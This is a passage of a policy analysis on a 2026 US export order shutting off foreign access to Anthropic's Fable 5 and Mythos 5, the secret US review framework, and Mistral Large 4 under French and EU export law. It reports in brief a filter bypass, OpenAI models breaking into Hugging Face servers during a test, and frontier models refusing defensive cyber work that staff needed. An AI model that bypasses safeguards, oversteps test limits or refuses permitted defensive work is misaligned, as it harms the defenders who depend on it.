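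As an alternative, Rozenshtein suggests that some answers could themselves be controlled technology, for example if they contain what someone needs to build a cyberattack tool. This avoids the problem of release, because the user receives the answer. In a separate article, Just Security gives the example of a user in a restricted country who gets a public model to write code for missile guidance. The argument would support controls on certain answers to certain people. It would support a ban on all answers to all foreigners only if Anthropic's filters can't separate dangerous answers from the rest, which was the point in dispute.

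The theory may also undermine itself. According to the Harvard essay, Anthropic had a plausible argument under the EAR's exclusion for published software and technology. That argument would normally be weak because nobody outside the company had the weights. But if answering a question releases the model, Anthropic had been releasing Fable 5 to the general public for three days before the letter arrived. Commerce would probably answer that customers who pay and accept restrictive terms are not the public, and it might win on that point.

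The 2025 control on model weights was still legally in effect, but it would not have helped Lutnick because it did not restrict remote access. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clearer authority over such access, but it was still pending when he acted.

Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued in Washington to have the order vacated. It told the court that the shutdown had done "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under ECRA, and that a model's output is informational material, which Congress has shielded from some emergency economic controls.

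Commerce lifted the order a week later, which gave Legion most of what it wanted and left a judge little to decide. No court appears to have ruled on the central question, and Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. A future administration can therefore send the same letter to another lab without a court having approved or rejected the theory.

### The case for acting alone and fast

Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model behind a set of filters, and Anthropic said at launch that the filters probably could not be made perfect. If someone found a general way to get past them, anyone with an account would have something close to Mythos 5.

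An official who hears that a respected company has bypassed a model's filters does not know how much the technique lets people do. Finding out takes days or weeks, during which a criminal or a foreign intelligence service could use the model. Hoefer, who is not arguing for the order, says critics underrate the fact that a government cannot take back a capability once it has spread, so the control may be useless by the time the government has proof. An is-informed letter takes effect the same day, while agreement among twenty governments takes months.

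There is also a case for making no exception for allies. A Chinese intelligence officer can open an account through a company in Frankfurt or with a stolen French identity. If the developer cannot check who its users are, anyone who can pass as French could use an exemption for France. BIS made much the same argument about chips in 2025.

If no foreign lab offered Mythos-level capabilities, Commerce also did not need allies' help to deny access to them, at least until a foreign lab caught up. Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 outperformed every other model supports the government on this point.

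The order also led Anthropic, in under three weeks, to produce a better classifier and promise the government earlier access to its models. The Commerce Department's spokesman defended the department's handling by citing how quickly the matter was resolved.

### What a control on every foreigner denied, and what it cost

Hoefer distinguishes two tests a government can use to decide when to control a model: whether the model has a dangerous skill, and whether it adds to what an adversary can already get. By the second test, the reported bypass did not justify the order. If a small older model and a Chinese one could produce the same demonstration, switching off Fable 5 kept nothing from attackers that they couldn't get elsewhere. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane.

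But the tests covered only what was in Amazon's report, so they could not rule out that somebody would extend the technique and reach the skills that only Mythos 5 had. Anthropic says nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, after thousands of hours of testing by its own staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of Commerce, later agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. This makes the danger look small, though an official on 12 June might reasonably have wanted to hear it from the center first.

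Mythos 5 differs because the public never had it. Anthropic had chosen its partners for defensive work. The order took the model from organisations that were repairing software, and kept it from attackers only if one of those partners was leaking or too close to China. The difficulty of sorting users by nationality also mattered less, because Anthropic knew who its partners were. Commerce could have listed allied organisations by name from the start, as it listed American ones two weeks later.

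Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports uncertainty among allies whose cyber capabilities suffered from losing access. This also weakens US security, since American companies and armed forces depend on networks in allied countries. For example, a Russian intelligence service could exploit a vulnerability in July that a German operator failed to find in June.

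The order also caused harm inside the United States. American customers lost access to both models, although the order didn't forbid them to use either. Foreign engineers at Anthropic lost permission to work on them, and Rozenshtein warned that such a control could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. He thinks that over time it would also make it very hard for American labs to recruit the foreign talent they rely on.

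The order's effect on trust may last longest. Froman compares the order to China's control of magnets and Iran's control of the Strait of Hormuz, because foreigners now know that Washington can cut off a technology they depend on. They can keep building on American models that they might suddenly lose access to, or they can use weaker models that nobody can switch off, such as open models from China or Mistral. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk-analysis firm RANE, also argues that the new limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell abroad. European officials were openly frustrated, and allied leaders soon proposed a trusted-partner arrangement.

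Eighteen days is too short to measure any of this in sales. But attackers gained little from Fable 5 that they couldn't get elsewhere, while every foreign customer learned that the US government could cut off their access to American models, and lifting the order could not undo that. A brief emergency stop on Fable 5 is defensible, but it is much harder to justify leaving known allied partners without Mythos 5 after their American counterparts had it back.

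### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers, although it had planned a general release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government had requested the change, and the company shared the customers' names with officials. In a statement quoted by RANE, OpenAI objected to making such government vetting the normal practice. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

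As far as anyone has disclosed, no export control was involved. OpenAI accepted the limit two weeks after seeing Commerce restrict the models of a competitor, Anthropic. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, sees the Anthropic order as a continuing threat behind every later request. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the result an opaque, "almost vibes-based system", as quoted by PYMNTS.

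The Center for American Progress also calls the Anthropic order a stark contradiction of the no-licensing clause in Executive Order 14409. Legally, the order probably didn't contradict the clause, because Trump wrote that nothing in that section authorizes a licensing requirement, and Lutnick relied on ECRA instead. That distinction offers little reassurance to a company planning a launch.

The executive order required a detailed framework for the voluntary reviews by 1 August. The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished one, but would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

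Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The first release was 132 pages, nearly all blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, could learn little from it beyond the names of two officials in the conversation. The government reached an agreement with the nonprofit later that month. But in early November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported on a letter in which the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents.

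There is a fair argument for keeping the government's tests for offensive cyber skills secret. If they were published, a developer could train its model to pass them, and an adversary could learn what worries Washington. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* accepts that argument but proposes a public threshold, based on computing power or capability, so that a developer knows whether the government will want to review its model. The rules on who may use a model during a review seem even easier to publish, since they reveal nothing about how to pass a test.

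Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, describes a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published by Lawfare in October. He asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5 before its release. If the framework gives US officials a period of exclusive access, the institute might have to wait, and Britain would lose the chance to find flaws that American testers had missed.

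As of December 2026, no published US rule requires a licence for a customer in an allied country to use an American frontier model over the internet. The only known order of that kind ended on 30 June. But is-informed letters are confidential, and Anthropic's became public because the company announced it, so other labs may have received one without their customers abroad knowing. Those customers also cannot find out whether a review will delay their access to the next model, or whether American customers will get it first. HSF Kramer advises businesses to check their supplier contracts and plan for the sudden loss of any AI system they depend on.

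Treating allies differently may be getting easier in practice. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the shutdown to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. With that data, a developer could keep French users connected while cutting off others, or obey an order to serve only Americans without also cutting off its American customers.

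## Mistral: what it could supply, what it depends on and what it wants

When the Commerce Department cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models in June 2026, Mistral had nothing as good to sell them. In October it released Mistral Large 4, its largest model so far. Large 4 is probably the best model from any country except the United States and China, but it is far behind the leading American models. It is also somewhat behind the best Chinese models that anyone can download, which limits what a French export control could achieve.

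### How good Large 4 is

Mistral offered a preview of the model through its API on 6 October and published the weights on 29 October. In between, it gave the model three more weeks of reinforcement learning, training in which a model gets feedback on its attempts at tasks. The press often calls the model ML4, and Mistral's nickname for it is Le Chonk.

Large 4 has about a trillion weights and uses roughly 50 billion of them to process each word fragment. Mistral trained it in about two months on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, said the cluster is in France and draws 10 megawatts, "a fraction of what all the competitors use" (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*).

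These figures allow a rough estimate of the training compute. A Grace Blackwell chip can do about 2.5×10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and a big training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 3,800 chips running for 60 days do about 2×10^25 operations. Using 8-bit arithmetic could double the figure. Either way, Large 4 is well under the 10^26 threshold in the January 2025 rule on model weights, so the rule would probably not have covered it even if Mistral had kept the weights to itself.

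The most useful independent comparison comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on many models and combines the results into an index. Artificial Analysis (2026) published a harder version of the index on 27 October. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) reports Large 4's score on a minor update of that version.

| Model | Country | Weights in late October | Index score |
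|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | United States | Closed | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | United States | Closed | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | United States | Closed | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | Not yet released | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | United States | Closed | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | China | Downloadable | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | China | Downloadable | 32 |
| Mistral Large 4 | France | Downloadable | 26 |

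Haiku is Anthropic's small, cheap model, and it beats every downloadable model in the table.

The preview had scored 38 on the previous version of the index. Downing (2026), in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, reported that with that score it was the best model outside the United States and China, but behind open models from four Chinese companies. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, in *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026), gives its rank as 64th of 225 models.

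The new tests are harder for every model, so Large 4's drop from 38 to 26 doesn't mean it got worse. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell only from 39 to 32, although DeepSeek had updated its model in the meantime, so the two drops aren't directly comparable. One possible explanation is that the new index relies more on private test questions and on scientific work, which open-weight models do badly at. In a test of research tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 63% and the best open-weight model scored 13%.

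Mistral's case is strongest in coding. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests whether a model can complete programming tasks by typing commands, the extra training raised Large 4's score from 28% to 41%. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese lab Z.ai, scored 40% (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*), and Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Artificial Analysis measured 67% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights were yet to be released, so Mistral leads the open models only if Kimi is left out.

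A wider coding index, also from Artificial Analysis, puts Large 4 level with GLM-5.3, but Large 4 uses 47% fewer tokens (word fragments) per task. That matters for running costs, which LeMagIT's *Open weight* (2026) called the model's biggest flaw at the time of the preview. The preview cost more than four times as much per task as open models of similar ability.

Mistral also published a study it had commissioned, in which human graders compared models blind. The graders preferred Large 4's code to that of three Chinese open models in 56% to 64% of cases, but preferred Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4 in 78%. The study is more believable because it includes Large 4's loss to Claude.

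Some of the company's other charts should be read more cautiously. Mistral claims first place among open models on FrontierCode 2.0, a private test of whether a software project would accept a model's changes. It reports 19.7% for its own model and 19.3% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Artificial Analysis ran the same benchmark with its own testing software and got 28% for the October version of the DeepSeek model. Franzen found a similar problem with another coding test, where Mistral's chart differed from the public leaderboard when the leaderboard used each model's best published set-up.

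### Cybersecurity and the refusal problem

Mistral promotes Large 4 mainly for defending computer networks. Stock called it "the best open-weight model on cyber in particular and coding", but Mistral's own release page seems to contradict the claim about cyber. The page lists Large 4 at 51% on the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, which covers finding, reproducing and patching software flaws, behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 57% and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 56%.

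Large 4 does better on one part of that index, CyberGym-E2E, where a model must reproduce a real memory flaw in open-source software and then patch it. The preview scored 82%, which Mistral called the highest of any model. The released version scored 79%, the same as MiMo-V2.6-Pro.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score close to zero on this test because they refuse to do it. Maier points out that the result therefore partly measures refusal policy. It is weak evidence of whether Large 4 is more skilled than the American models, and nothing in the published results suggests that it is. But the reason for a refusal doesn't matter to a customer who needs the task done.

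That happened to Hugging Face, the website where Mistral and most other labs publish their weights. In July, OpenAI models broke into its servers during a test. Its staff tried to respond with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, but these refused much of the work, so the staff switched to an open model from Z.ai, a Chinese company. The case supports Mistral's argument that defenders need a model whose owner can't turn them away. It also shows that a company in a hurry may choose a Chinese model.

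Mistral reports that the released version of Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, the highest rate it measured among open models, compared with 87% for GLM-5.3. But anyone with the published weights can train the model to stop refusing, and Maier notes that none of Mistral's refusal figures measures how hard that is. During the preview, Mistral gave vetted partners and state authorities a version with fewer restrictions, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos, and it did not publish that version. Mistral also said it had seen some cyber misuse among users of its own service and was adjusting the safeguards.

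### Which restricted uses it could replace

A European bank that lost access to an American model could move much of its work to Large 4, including summarising documents, writing routine code and answering customers. Large 4 would make more mistakes, and staff would have to do more checking. It might even be more convenient than the American model for scanning the bank's own software for known kinds of flaw, or for automated penetration testing, in which a model attacks the bank's systems to find weak points. Some of Mistral's customers already use it for that. Booz Allen, an American defence contractor, reported that in its internal test Large 4 matched other leading cyber models at detecting vulnerabilities.

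Large 4 would not replace Mythos 5 for finding and exploiting unknown flaws, the work that made Mythos 5 worth restricting. No published result shows Large 4 doing that at a similar level. It also seems a poor substitute for Mythos 5 on long, difficult software projects, where American models have a large lead. The weak scores of the other open models suggest it would be a poor substitute in research-level science too.

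A hostile buyer has even less need for Mistral. On each automated coding and cyber benchmark that Mistral published with the weights, a downloadable Chinese model either beats Large 4 or comes within about two points of it. If the United States and France both restricted their models, a user in Tehran could still download DeepSeek's or Z.ai's. As of late 2026, French cooperation would therefore deny an adversary very little, though not nothing, because human graders did prefer Large 4's code.

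Hardware also makes some difference. Mistral's compressed version of Large 4 runs on four Nvidia B200 or B300 chips, which are expensive. A buyer under a US chip embargo would have to smuggle them, rent them abroad or use slower hardware. Chinese open models of a similar size have the same drawback, though smaller ones need less hardware.

Mistral might overtake the Chinese open models, which is plausible in coding, or Chinese labs might stop publishing their best weights. Stock has said that Chinese models may come under export controls in future. Either change would make Mistral the main source of downloadable models near the frontier, and the French government's decisions would then matter a great deal.

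### Chips, money and who could apply pressure

Mistral describes itself as a supplier of sovereign AI, meaning AI that a state or company can run without another state's permission. Customers who hold the weights get much of that independence, but Mistral itself depends on American technology at almost every stage of producing them.

**Chips.** Mistral trains its models on Nvidia chips, which are subject to US export law even in France. Washington could require a licence for new deliveries. Chips already installed would keep running and Large 4 would stay available, but the next model could be delayed by a year or more. Restricting replacement parts and software updates would cause trouble sooner. Mistral could stockpile chips, rent computing power elsewhere or train smaller models more efficiently. No European company makes a comparable chip in quantity, and switching to Chinese chips would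 create new problems with Washington.

The threat to cut off Mistral's chips is large but hard to use. Carrying it out to stop a French company from selling a model that trails DeepSeek's would be far out of proportion, and every other European buyer of Nvidia chips would see that it could lose its supply too. Cutting off the chips would make more sense if Mistral were about to publish a model close to Mythos in capability.

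**Data centres.** Mistral's expansion plans increase this dependence. In August Mistral's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) announced up to 1 gigawatt of computing capacity by 2030, a hundred times the power of the cluster that trained Large 4. At the same power per chip, a gigawatt would supply around 380,000 chips. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, plans to increase capacity sixfold within a year. If a training run grew in proportion, it would pass 10^26 operations in two months. A closed Mistral model could then fall under the 2025 rule if BIS ever enforced it.

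Owning its data centres gives Mistral some protection from US orders. A US cloud company would have to obey an American order to stop serving a customer, whereas Mistral runs its European service itself, under European law. Ownership also gives the French government influence over Mistral, because a gigawatt of data centres needs land, grid connections and permits, which the state could make easier or harder to get. The state would also be a natural customer for the capacity. The EU has less to offer or withhold day to day, but its law puts duties on developers of large models wherever in the Union they build. Mistral could spread its sites over several countries to limit any one government's influence, although it could hardly leave the EU without losing its main selling point.

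In July 2026, Microsoft agreed to put billions of dollars into Mistral's European computing infrastructure. *Microsoft's multibillion-dollar Mistral deal gives regulated industries European alternative to US-controlled AI* (Hsiao, 2026) presents the deal as an answer for companies and ministries that want advanced AI without handing control of their data to US-run infrastructure. The arrangement is odd because an American company is paying for part of that independence.

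The deal gives the US government some leverage over Mistral through Microsoft. Washington can't easily order Mistral to stop serving a customer in the Gulf, but it can restrict what Microsoft supplies or resells. How much that would hurt Mistral depends on the contract, for instance on whether Microsoft pays in advance. Mistral can limit the damage by finding other buyers for the capacity, and it has begun to. It sells what it calls European Compute Units, multi-year commitments that customers can later exchange for computing time. The heads of the Dutch chip-machine maker ASML, the shipping group CMA CGM, the travel-technology company Amadeus and the French public investor Caisse des Dépôts endorsed the plan. Customers like these would also be powerful allies for Mistral in a dispute with either government.

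**Resale.** Mistral sells its models directly and through partners. Customers of its own service can choose to have their requests processed in Europe or the United States. American regulators can easily reach anything processed in the United States, but customers worried about this can choose Europe or download the weights. Mistral warns that even European requests may involve limited data transfers to subcontractors outside the region.

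**Investors.** In September Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation above €21 billion from investors including South Korea's Samsung, 商傳媒 reported. The American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is also a backer. Shareholders with small stakes can't make a company follow a foreign government's export policy, so this is probably the weakest lever on the list. It would become stronger if Washington threatened sanctions, because Mistral needs to raise a lot more money for its planned gigawatt of data centres, and the threat would scare off investors long before any sanction took effect. Money from European industry and the French state would reduce that risk, but would also tie Mistral more closely to Paris.

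The strongest US measures therefore affect future models and cannot retrieve Large 4. France has more direct power over Mistral because it can change the law that applies to the company's headquarters, but it also has the most to lose by doing so.

### Why Mistral gives away its weights

Publishing models that are expensive to train makes business sense for Mistral because most of its customers run them in their own data centres or cloud accounts. These customers want to inspect the models, adapt them with their own data and keep what they have built. Mistral earns money by helping them do this, and by selling computing power and access to customers who would rather not run the models themselves. The free downloads also serve as advertising to companies that would otherwise choose an American service.

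June's shutdown made the pitch much easier. Stock told Nolan that customers in finance, manufacturing and healthcare ask above all for "business continuity", because they worry about losing access to closed models. Once the weights are public, he argued, "it's impossible to cut off access". That is true of the copy a customer already has, but the customer still depends on Mistral for the next version, and old models lose value quickly.

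Mistral has made its licence terms more restrictive. The Decoder reported that the company released its previous model, Large 3, under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone use and resell the software. Large 4 has a custom licence. Users can still download, change and use the model commercially for free, but a company that wants to offer it to others as a service has to buy a separate licence from Mistral.

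Paris could use this clause for export controls by telling Mistral to refuse such licences to cloud companies in certain countries, or to make those companies check who their customers are. Mistral already has the contracts and a commercial reason to enforce them. The clause would not stop a foreign army from running the model on its own machines, and a host in a country that ignores French copyright could disregard it. Still, it might be the least demanding request an American negotiator could make.

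A government licence for exports would affect Mistral very differently depending on what it covered:

| Licence required for | Effect on Mistral |
|---|---|
| Remote access from listed countries | Some lost sales and the cost of checking users, but most customers run the model themselves |
| Private sale of weights to listed countries | Slower sales, roughly as for a maker of other dual-use software |
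| Publishing weights at all | The end of the open business for any model covered |

Requiring a licence to publish model weights would be so severe because anyone in any country can download them once they are public. Mistral could not publish a model for Germany and withhold it from Iran, so licensing officials would have to treat every release as an export to the least trusted country. If they refused a licence, Mistral would be left selling closed models in direct competition with much better American ones. It could still deliver weights privately to European banks and ministries, which would preserve some of its appeal, but it would lose the outside developers who test and improve public models.

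A short review before publication would be much less damaging. Mistral waited about three weeks between the preview and the release of the weights, and used the time for tests with cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities. The voluntary American scheme has a similar period, of up to 30 days. If a review had a firm deadline and clear grounds for refusal, Mistral could probably fit it into its normal schedule. An open-ended review would be riskier, because a six-month delay could make a leading open model outdated.

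Mistral reportedly joined Nvidia in July 2026 in lobbying against curbs on exports of open-weight models, but the report comes from a news aggregator and is weak evidence of who signed what. Both companies have reason to oppose such curbs, since Mistral needs to publish its models and Nvidia sells chips to people who run downloaded models. Mistral says it is an enthusiastic contributor to two industry groups that support open models, the Nvidia Nemotron Coalition and the Open Secure AI Alliance.

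### Mensch's case for building, and two objections

*Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) summarises "Build or surrender", an essay Mensch published on 15 October. Mensch called leaving frontier models to the United States and China "a fundamental mistake" that would cost Europe "what remains of its place in the world". He wrote that Europe had made the same choice with the internet and now pays American cloud and software companies more than €260 billion a year. The owner of a closed model decides its price, what people may use it for and which versions remain available. Five days later, Mensch warned that Europe would get "leftovers" if it stopped building.

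By November the argument was about war as well as trade. In *KI als Kriegswaffe?* (2026), on the German portal freenet.de, Mensch warned that European companies could soon lose access to the best American and Chinese models if governments class AI as a weapon of war, and said he wants Europe to take an independent approach.

The June order exempted no ally, which is good evidence for part of Mensch's argument. He also sells the solution he recommends, but that doesn't make him wrong about the problem.

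Mensch's argument that frontier models are weapons is awkward for Mistral, because it would also apply to a French frontier model, and France does not normally let companies distribute weapons freely. He needs governments to restrict American and Chinese models as dangerous while accepting that Mistral's are safe enough to give away. For now he can defend that distinction by pointing out that Mistral's models are less capable. Mistral is raising money to catch up, and the defence will weaken as it does.

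Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and the head of Legora, a Swedish company that makes AI software for lawyers, argue instead that Europe will gain more from using frontier AI than from building it. They have a good case. Mistral, a company worth €21 billion, needed two months and a cluster of 3,800 chips to produce Large 4, which still scores below Anthropic's cheapest current model in the table. A hospital that wants better diagnoses gets more from the best available model than from the best European one. Building frontier AI also would not keep all the money in Europe, since a large part of the cost of a data centre goes to Nvidia.

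Mensch's better reply is that even a weaker model is insurance, because a customer with no alternative has to accept whatever terms the supplier sets. For that, Europe needs a decent model, enough chips in Europe to run it and customers who have practised switching, but it doesn't need to reach the frontier. A downloaded Chinese model on European servers would provide most of that insurance, and Mistral seems to agree to some extent, because in August it began offering Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own platform. Two months later Stock questioned whether companies can trust Chinese open models, because, he said, someone could alter them to leak a customer's secrets. Running such a model on closely watched European machines reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

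Both sides overstate how stark the choice is between building and using AI models. The evidence supports paying for a European fallback. It doesn't yet show that Europe needs to match Anthropic, or that Mistral could do so with a sixfold increase in computing power.

The other objection concerns security. An American official could argue that if Paris shields Mistral from controls, every US restriction would in effect subsidize a French competitor, which would spend the money on better models and then publish them. Since Large 4 does cyber work that the American models refuse, Mistral would be undoing a safety decision as well as an export control.

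This argument is logically sound, but present facts give it little support. DeepSeek and Xiaomi already give away models that score higher on the Cyber Index, so stopping Mistral would mostly remove the option that is subject to a friendly government's law. Defenders in allied countries would be the first to be affected. The argument should carry more weight if Mistral comes close to matching the best closed models, and France would do well to decide how it would respond before Mistral has a finished model and is impatient to release it.

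### Other allied labs

Companies in other allied countries could raise the same problem as Mistral. Cohere, in Toronto, sells businesses models to run on their own servers and has published the weights of several, so Canada would face much the same choice on a smaller scale. Britain's case is different because its strongest lab, Google DeepMind, belongs to the American company Alphabet, and Washington can apply pressure through the parent. South Korea's government supports a group of domestic developers, including LG and SK Telecom, that are building national models, and Japan has several smaller labs, such as Sakana AI and Preferred Networks. In the October tests that Downing reported, Large 4 outperformed every model from these countries, so none of them was then a better substitute for a restricted American model. But an agreement with France alone would give the other countries a reason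 to recruit Mistral's customers, and perhaps its staff.

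## What French and EU law could restrict if Paris agreed to match a US control

If Washington asked France to stop Mistral from supplying a capable model to a named Chinese company, and Paris was willing to help, French officials' options would depend on how the company would get the model. Within weeks, they could probably require a licence for a sale of closed weights. They could control open weights only before Mistral published them. They have no clear power to restrict hosted access, where the customer uses the model on Mistral's servers.

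The main law is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), usually called the Dual-Use Regulation, which applies directly in all 27 member states. Exporters need a licence for anything on the common EU list in Annex I. National authorities can also require one for unlisted items in certain circumstances.

### The common list has no entry for AI models

Annex I covers more than 1,800 items, from nuclear reactors to lasers, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). None of them is a general-purpose AI model or its weights. The closest entry is probably the one for software specially designed to generate, control or deliver "intrusion software", which might cover a model built only for hacking. Mistral sells Large 4 for uses ranging from coding to customer service, so it would be hard to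 argue that the model was specially designed for intrusion.

The latest version of the list took effect on 20 November 2026. *Check your material master*, a guide from the customs-software company AEB, includes chipmaking equipment, integrated circuits, heat-resistant materials and some information-security libraries in its summary of changes. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) also mentions advanced computing chips. Neither mentions AI models, and in 2026 nobody in Brussels or the national capitals appears to have publicly proposed listing them. A proposal could still come from the Commission's review of the whole regulation. MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026) reported a public consultation, open until 15 October, on whether the rules remain fit for purpose.

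### What counts as an export

Under the regulation, a company exports software or technology when it sends them electronically outside the EU or makes them available electronically to people there. Mistral would therefore be exporting a model if it sent a company in Shanghai a private download link. The regulation defines dual-use items broadly enough to include nearly anything with both civil and military uses, and a capable model plausibly has both. Lawyers could still argue about whether weights are "software" or "technology", because they are numbers and not program instructions.

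Hosted access is harder to bring under these rules, because the Chinese company sends questions and receives answers but never obtains the model. French officials could argue that Mistral has made the software "available" to anyone who can operate it, but the more natural reading is that the foreign user must be able to obtain the software itself. The preamble to the EU law mentions the cloud only to suggest general licences or common interpretations that would reduce paperwork for exporters transmitting software to it. The US government adopted the broader reading for its June 2026 order, contrary to its own earlier guidance, but that would carry little weight with a French judge.

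French officials might do better with the rules on technical assistance, which cover advice, training and other technical services, including those a company provides electronically. Suppose a Chinese engineer working on a nuclear missile asks a Mistral model how to repair its navigation gyroscope, which is on the EU control list. Mistral is arguably providing technical assistance for a listed item, even though the model itself is unlisted. If officials tell Mistral about the missile work, it needs a licence to continue. This could justify cutting off a missile designer, but it would not support requiring a licence for every Chinese customer who uses the model for ordinary office work.

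### Stopping one sale by letter

Article 4 of the regulation is a catch-all control that can be used against a named company. It lets the national authority tell an exporter that an unlisted item needs a licence because of what the buyer may do with it, much as the US Commerce Department does with an is-informed letter. France can use this power for closed weights under existing law, but only if the expected use is on a short list.

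That list includes chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and missiles that can carry them. This ground applies to every country outside the EU, and officials need only believe that the item "may be" intended for such a use. If the Chinese company designs ballistic missiles, the French government could write to Mistral immediately.

The next ground is military use in a country under an arms embargo, which may not cover China. The European Parliament and Council defined an arms embargo as one imposed by a decision or common position of the Council, where EU ministers meet, by a decision of the security organisation OSCE, or by a binding resolution of the UN Security Council. The EU's embargo on China instead comes from a political declaration that European leaders issued in Madrid in June 1989, after the killings around Tiananmen Square. Read literally, the definition excludes that embargo,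 so Mistral would have a good argument against a French letter that relied on this ground.

Even if a court accepted the 1989 declaration, "military end-use" means less than it seems to. It covers building an item into a weapon or other product on a national military list, and some uses in making or maintaining such products. A model inside an armed drone would count. A Chinese army unit that used the model to search foreign networks for weaknesses probably would not, although cyberattacks are the danger that the US government cited most in June. (The remaining ground concerns parts for illegally exported arms, which is irrelevant here.)

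Article 5's catch-all for cyber-surveillance covers only products that are specially designed to monitor people covertly and that a buyer may use for repression or serious human rights abuses. Large 4 is not such a product, but a model that Mistral adapted to sort intercepted messages for a police force might be. Authorities mostly apply these rules to traditional spying equipment. The European Commission counted 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance items in 2024, and 233 of them were for systems that intercept telecommunications.

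The EU usually keeps dual-use goods from particular foreign companies by putting those companies on a sanctions list. In November 2026 the Council added 15 entities tied to Russia's war industry, according to The Brussels Times' *Russia’s military suppliers face stricter EU trade restrictions, one entity delisted* (2026). Sanctions can also ban services, as the EU has done with some business software and consulting for Russia, so they could cover hosted access. But all 27 governments must agree, and there must be a legal ground for listing the company. The EU has listed Chinese companies for supporting Russia's war, and in 2020 it listed one, Tianjin Huaying Haitai, under its separate sanctions regime for cyberattacks. To list a Chinese AI lab that fitted none of the existing regimes, the Council would have to create a new one.

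### A French list, by ministerial order

France has a more flexible option in Article 9, which lets a member state ban exports of unlisted dual-use items, or require licences for them, for reasons of public security or human rights. France would have to give the Commission and the other member states its precise reasons, but it wouldn't need their approval.

France used this power in 2024 to control exports of quantum computers and chip technology. The economy minister, Bruno Le Maire, could issue the order without a vote in Parliament. He signed it on 2 February, and the government published it on 10 February. From 1 March exporters needed a licence, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

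The French Ministry of the Economy's *Arrêté du 2 février 2024 relatif aux exportations vers les pays tiers* (2024) covers software and know-how as well as machines. For one advanced type of transistor, it controls the "process recipes", the settings for individual manufacturing steps. The order is a useful precedent for AI because it shows that a national export control list can cover intangible items.

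The ministry also decided which quantum computers need a licence, using a sliding scale of size and reliability. A machine with 34 to 99 working qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, needs a licence only if a standard two-qubit operation fails at most once in 10,000 times. For 100 to 199 qubits, the limit is once in 1,000. Every machine with 2,000 or more qubits needs a licence, however unreliable it is.

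An entry for AI models could similarly combine training compute with test scores, but it would be harder to write. Engineers can count qubits, but a model's score depends on who runs the test and with what software, as the disputes over Mistral's own charts showed. Developers also keep finding ways to make models more capable with the same amount of compute.

With such an entry in force, Mistral would need a licence to send closed weights anywhere outside the EU. Officials could approve a sale to a Canadian bank and refuse the sale to the Chinese company. An obvious first candidate for control would be the less restricted version of Large 4, which Mistral gave to vetted cybersecurity partners but never published.

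France would need a reason of its own, since a request from Washington isn't a ground for control under Article 9, but the EU's Court of Justice has interpreted public security broadly. In *Werner*, a 1995 case about a German company that wanted to sell a furnace to Libya, the court held that a serious disturbance to foreign relations can affect a country's security. Paris could therefore give some weight to its alliances, although evidence that the model helped people attack French networks would be a much stronger reason.

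Mistral could also argue that the control was disproportionate because free Chinese models already rival Large 4. The argument would be much weaker for a future Mistral model that was far more capable than any free model.

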